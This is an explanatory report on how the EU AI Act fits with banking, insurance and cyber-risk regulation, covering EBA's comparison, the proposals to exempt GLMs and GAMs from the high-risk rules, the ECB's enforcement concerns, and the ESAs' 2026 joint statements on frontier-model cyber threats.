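EBA found "no significant contradictions" between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law. It described the Act as complementary to sector law, though firms would need to make some effort to integrate the two. It saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines. Four days later, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that reached a similar conclusion. According to Vixio, Parliament called existing sector law "mainly sufficient" for current uses of AI by firms, but warned that unclear overlaps could raise compliance costs and slow adoption.

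The EBA added a disclaimer that the exercise sets no supervisory expectations. A bank therefore cannot cite a favourable grade in the factsheet as a defence, and a national supervisor may interpret a particular overlap differently.

The main objection to this finding is that two laws can be costly to follow together even if obeying one never means breaking the other. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* argues that the absence of significant contradictions does not mean that the frameworks fit together smoothly, or that satisfying the prudential supervisor is enough to comply with the AI Act. The law firm attributes the problem to different aims, because prudential rules protect financial stability and the Act centres on fundamental rights. It expects banks to reuse many of their controls over models and technology but to produce separate evidence for the Act, especially on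 bias testing and data governance.

The contrast in aims is slightly oversimplified, because EBA also compared the Act with consumer credit law, which exists to protect borrowers. But the results fit the argument quite well, since the only full match was with that law and the matches were weakest where the Act protects applicants from harms that cost the bank little.

EBA's text concedes much of the objection. The letter states that the Act provides no derogation for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, although financial law already regulates all three extensively, and the factsheet acknowledges that integration will take work. Neither document claims that compliance with banking law is enough. The objection is therefore strongest against a quick reading of the headline finding, which could lead a bank to conclude that it has little left to do. A fair criticism is that EBA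 does not estimate how much work remains. The grades don't show this, since "partially aligned" could mean adding a paragraph to an existing policy or rebuilding a data set.

### EBA's plans for 2026 and 2027

EBA announced that in 2026 and 2027 it would work towards a common approach between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. It also planned to advise the Commission's AI Office and take part in a subgroup on financial services under the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act.

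EBA's draft work plan, the *Single Programming Document 2027–2029* (January 2026), listed follow-up discussions on explainability, bias and fairness, human oversight and incident reporting, with "guidance as appropriate" for firms and supervisors. The Act offers banks no synergy on bias or human oversight, so EBA seems to have chosen its topics with the gaps in mind. EBA also singled out creditworthiness assessments for attention in its consumer protection work and suggested the AI Act as a subject for supervisors' training.

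For 2027 the draft included possible opinions, guidelines or thematic reports to support the Act's implementation in banking and payments. This is consistent with the November finding, which ruled out only an immediate need for guidelines, but it suggests that EBA did not consider the comparison final. Whether banks get guidance before December 2027 may depend on staff time. The draft contained 208 tasks for 2027, and 78 of them had legal deadlines. The AI Act guidance had none. EBA was also working through about 140 mandates under the latest package of banking legislation, for which it had received no extra staff.

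Some of the sector rules have changed since EBA compared them with the AI Act. By mid-June 2026 EBA had published revised guidelines on internal governance, which it presented as simpler and more proportionate for banks. The annex to the November letter cites the earlier version, so a bank that relies on governance rules to meet the Act's quality management duty should check the annex's references against the new text.

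## Where the authorities agree, where they differ and how they coordinate

A financial group that owns a bank, an insurer and an investment firm has to apply all three authorities' documents on AI at once. ESMA, EIOPA and EBA issued these documents over eighteen months, in different formats and to different addressees. Nothing the authorities have published shows that they planned the documents together, which would have made the group's task easier.

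### Joint work on AI and the common ground

The three authorities took a common position on a related subject, big data (the analysis of very large and varied data sets), in a joint report in March 2018. They concluded that existing law already dealt with many of the risks to consumers and that new legislation would be premature.

AI has had only a small place in the Joint Committee's general programme since then. The Joint Committee of the ESAs' *2026 Work Programme* (2025) mentions it only in a plan to connect two kinds of regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test new products under supervision. Some member states already run sandboxes for finance, and the AI Act requires all of them to set up at least one for AI. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union have since moved the deadline for the AI sandboxes to 2 August 2027, so much of this work will probably happen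 later than the committee planned. The programme did not include a joint interpretation of the AI Act for finance.

Huertas's (2026) summary, *Joint Committee Of The ESAs' Annual Report 2025*, lists AI-enabled scams among the subjects of the committee's consumer education work but gives far more space to DORA. The AI Board's subgroup on financial services, which EBA plans to attend, is a more natural place than the committee to discuss how the AI Act applies to banks and insurers, but it is advisory and cannot bind the ESAs or national supervisors.

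The three authorities agree that financial law already applies to AI and that firms should match their controls to the risk. ESMA and EIOPA both hold a firm's board responsible for its AI, including tools from outside suppliers, and expect suitable data, testing and records. EBA found many of the same duties in banking law but set no expectations of its own.

### Generalised linear models and the high-risk list

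The authorities' sectors could end up with different rules for the same statistical method. Logistic regression, a common type of GLM, estimates the probability *p* of an event from a weighted sum of inputs:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default with *z* = −3 + 2 × (share of income spent on debt) + 1 × (missed payments in the past year). An applicant who spends half their income on debt and has missed one payment gets *z* = −1, which corresponds to a default risk of about 27%. Without the missed payment, *z* is −2 and the risk is about 12%. A health insurer could use the same kind of formula to estimate the chance of a hospital stay, with inputs such as age and smoking. In both cases, anyone with the formula can see how each input changes the result.

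If such a formula counts as an AI system, both uses are high-risk under the AI Act. In EIOPA's *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (13 April 2026), its chair, Petra Hielkema, asked Parliament, Council and Commission to change this for insurance. *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia, Simionato and colleagues, 2026) quotes the amendment, which would have exempted life and health insurance systems "relying solely on" GLMs or generalised additive models (GAMs) under human supervision. A GAM replaces the fixed weight for an input with a curve, so risk can, for example, rise slowly with age up to 50 and quickly afterwards.

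EIOPA argued that these models are transparent, that insurers use them widely and that they do not pose the risks that justify the Act's stricter governance. It also thought that treating them like newer, more complex methods would defeat the Omnibus's aim of simplification. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), EIOPA added that insurers have used GLMs since the 1980s and that the models are not autonomous.

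EIOPA's amendment would have left the bank's formula on the high-risk list. For banking, the ECB had requested an exemption a month earlier, in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), for much the same reasons. It added that its guide to banks' capital models already exempts GLMs from the stricter expectations it has for complex models. The ECB would still have counted a GLM as high-risk where the model formed part of a more complex AI system.

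| Use of a logistic regression | Current AI Act, if it is an AI system | EIOPA's amendment | ECB's proposal for credit scoring | If GLMs are not AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | High-risk | Exempt under human supervision | No change | Outside the high-risk rules |
| Scoring individuals for credit | High-risk | No change | Exempt | Outside the high-risk rules |

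The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) publicly backed EIOPA two days after the letter's date. AAE (2026) argued that a GLM needs a person to calibrate it and make any material change, and that a broad classification would draw supervisors' attention away from newer systems that they understand less well. Industry bodies wanted to go further than the amendment. Insurance Europe asked for clarification that GLMs are outside the Act's scope, and the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL wanted the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition of an AI system.

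The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected to the whole Omnibus because it reopened key parts of the Act before they had started to apply. This general objection does not address the technical case for GLMs.

A more specific objection is that a transparent model can still be unfair. If an insurer's formula includes postcode, its staff can see the weight given to each area, but they have to test the resulting prices to learn whether customers from one ethnic minority pay more. The high-risk rules require this kind of work whatever method a system uses, because Annex III classifies systems by their use. An exemption for transparent models would leave customers to rely on insurance, equality and data protection law.

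This loss would be smaller than it looks for insurers, because EIOPA's 2025 opinion covers AI systems that are not high-risk. An exempted GLM that still counted as AI would be subject to the opinion's detailed expectations on fairness and records. If GLMs did not count as AI systems, only general insurance law would apply. A bank with an exempt credit model would have no equivalent EBA opinion to follow, though EBA's guidelines on granting loans would still apply.

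The Commission's guidance has not settled whether a GLM is an AI system. AAE reads the February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system as excluding GLMs, because these models do not go beyond basic data processing. The German actuarial association, DAV (2026), finds that the guidelines leave considerable room for interpretation on linear and logistic regression. DAV's reading seems safer for firms to plan on, since AAE itself wanted lawmakers to make the exclusion explicit.

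### The fate of EIOPA's amendments

EIOPA also proposed adding a paragraph to Article 96 of the Act under which all three ESAs "may provide input" to guidelines on how the Act applies to banks, investment firms, insurers and reinsurers. EIOPA expected this to reduce duplication between the Act and sector rules. The ESAs would have had a right to contribute but no power to decide the guidelines' content, and the proposed paragraph did not mention insurance brokers or payment institutions.

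EBA's and EIOPA's positions are compatible, although they sound opposed. EBA saw no immediate need to write new guidelines of its own or revise existing ones, while EIOPA wanted lawmakers to change the AI Act. EBA was already planning to advise the AI Office, and EIOPA's amendment would have given that work a firmer legal basis.

Lawmakers did not adopt the GLM exemption. On 10 July 2026, two days after the date of the final regulation, EIOPA raised the subject again, this time with the Commission alone, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The proposal on guidance seems to have failed too, as it is missing from the summary of the main changes in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and from an independent list of Parliament's and the Council's changes.

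Parliament and Council kept an existing AI Act rule on national guidance. A national AI authority that plans guidance on AI systems in a field covered by other EU law must consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate". This gives national financial supervisors a say in such guidance, but the rule does not mention the ESAs.

EIOPA's remaining route is the Commission's guidance. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, including those for credit scoring and life and health insurance, and invited comments until 23 June. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act (Lehtmets, 2026, *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*). The law firm Paul, Weiss still described them as a draft after the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24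 July.

*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarised AAE's concern that undefined terms in the draft could bring standard actuarial techniques into the high-risk category. AAE wanted the Commission to confirm that GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate the time until an event such as death, are not AI systems. It had some reason to worry, since one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system reviews life insurance applications using mortality tables. AAE also wanted sign-off by an insurer's actuarial function to count as human oversight.

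The Commission's decision on this also matters for banks. If it states clearly that a standalone GLM is not an AI system, the high-risk rules will apply to neither the bank's formula nor the insurer's. An exception only for insurance would preserve the difference between the sectors. It would also be harder to defend in court, because point 5(c) of Annex III contains no exception for particular methods.

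The Commission does not appear to have published separate guidelines on how the Act fits with financial law. It told respondents to its consultation, including AAE (2026), that further guidance on the Act would follow. In a recital to the Omnibus, lawmakers set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the Act's overlap with product law, such as the rules on medical devices, but set none for financial law. EBA's comparison could therefore still be the only detailed official account of the overlap with financial law in December 2027, with nothing comparable for high-risk insurance systems.

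### Two authorities for one credit model

The AI Act normally makes a firm's financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules on its financial AI systems. This should allow one authority to judge a model under both the Act and financial regulation. The euro area's largest banks are an exception, because the ECB supervises their capital and risk management but considers enforcing the AI Act outside its mandate. A national authority has to enforce it.

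The ECB explained how the two authorities could give conflicting guidance. Many large banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. The AI Act does not treat these models as high-risk, but the CRR requires them to play an essential role in approving loans. They are therefore closely linked to the credit-scoring models that the Act does treat as high-risk.

Suppose the ECB has accepted a bank's capital model partly because the length of an applicant's employment helps to predict default. A year later, the national authority finds that this input puts women who have taken career breaks at a disadvantage and tells the bank to remove it. Removing it may make the bank's predictions less accurate, and the bank may need the ECB's permission to change the model. Each authority has applied its own law correctly, but the bank has to satisfy both.

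The ECB's main remedy was for authorities to share more information. National AI authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's common supervisory system are already supposed to report relevant findings to the ECB. The ECB wanted an explicit legal basis for sending information to these authorities, and for similar exchanges between national banking supervisors and AI authorities. It also wanted the reporting duty to cover AI authorities that are not banking supervisors. It admitted that sharing more information would not fully remove the conflict, because the two authorities would still apply different requirements and would probably assess the models at different times.

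In its resolution of 25 November 2025, the European Parliament urged supervisors to interpret the rules consistently, share information and coordinate across borders, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. It also wanted clearer and more proportionate guidance from the Commission and supervisors instead of new rules. Four days earlier, the EBA had drawn attention to the need for authorities to cooperate.

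A resolution cannot create the legal basis the ECB wanted, and Parliament and the Council left Article 74, which contains the reporting duty, unchanged in the Omnibus. They added a recital asking the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement, but a recital gives the ECB no power to share confidential findings. EBA's planned common approach may help supervisors agree on timing and methods, but it cannot settle which authority should prevail when the two laws conflict.

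### The joint texts of 2026 on cyber risk

The three authorities found it easier to take a joint position on attackers' use of AI. On 7 July 2026, the ESAs (2026) supported a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole. The ESRB said that frontier AI models could make cyber-attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The ESAs urged firms to adapt their defences and invited national supervisors to take the threat into account. They said they were working with these supervisors to clarify supervisory expectations.

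The ESAs followed this on 31 July 2026 with a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (JC 2026 25). Frontier models can also help defenders, but the ESAs noted that defenders, unlike attackers, have to test their changes before using them. They were also concerned that one successful attack on infrastructure shared by many firms could disrupt all of them.

The ESAs encouraged firms to revise their controls in three areas:

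- **Prevention.** Firms should know what systems, software and data they have, including AI components, limit access to them and fix weaknesses sooner.
- **Detection.** Firms should move from periodic checks towards continuous monitoring, and can use AI to support their security staff.
- **Management.** Firms should protect their backups, test whether they could withstand AI-assisted attacks and plan for several systems failing at once.

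The ESAs also want firms to set up suitable governance "without delay" and to review their risk appetite framework, which sets out how much risk the board will accept. The review should cover a firm's own use of frontier models and its indirect exposure to them. National supervisors should ensure that boards are committed to reducing the risk, have response plans ready and spend enough on security. The ESAs drew attention to the ECB's request that the chief executives of large banks deal promptly with security weaknesses that earlier inspections had found.

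All of this is subject to proportionality. An annex gives examples for firms of different sizes and levels of risk. A small investment firm might run basic automated scans, for instance, while a large bank might use AI to look for weaknesses in real time. The ESAs acknowledged that faster fixes carry risks, and they recommended testing and a way to undo a faulty update.

The annex adds no requirements, and *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026) presents the statement as a basis for discussion between firms and supervisors. Like EIOPA's opinion, though, the statement may matter in practice, because a supervisor could use the examples when judging whether a bank's defences meet DORA.

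DORA made a common text easier because it is a single regulation that applies directly to banks, insurers and investment firms. The ESAs could therefore refer to the same duties on risk management, testing, incidents and suppliers in every sector. For advice, insurance pricing and lending, they would have had to reconcile different laws, many of them directives that each member state has put into its own legislation. The threat is also much the same for each kind of firm, whereas an unsuitable fund, an unfair premium and a wrongly refused loan are different harms.

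Under DORA, the ESAs already work together to oversee technology suppliers that are critical to EU finance. One ESA leads on each supplier, and by November 2025 they had designated nineteen suppliers as critical. In the July statement, the ESAs said that they had asked relevant suppliers how they were managing the risks from frontier models, and that they expected to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

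The AI Act played a smaller part in the statement. The ESAs referred to its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but those duties fall on the models' developers, so a bank has to look mainly to DORA for how to protect itself. The statement did not cover GLMs, fairness to customers or how authorities divide enforcement.

In their autumn 2026 risk update, the ESAs (2026) named emerging technologies, external dependencies and private credit (lending by investors other than banks) as key vulnerabilities of the EU financial system.
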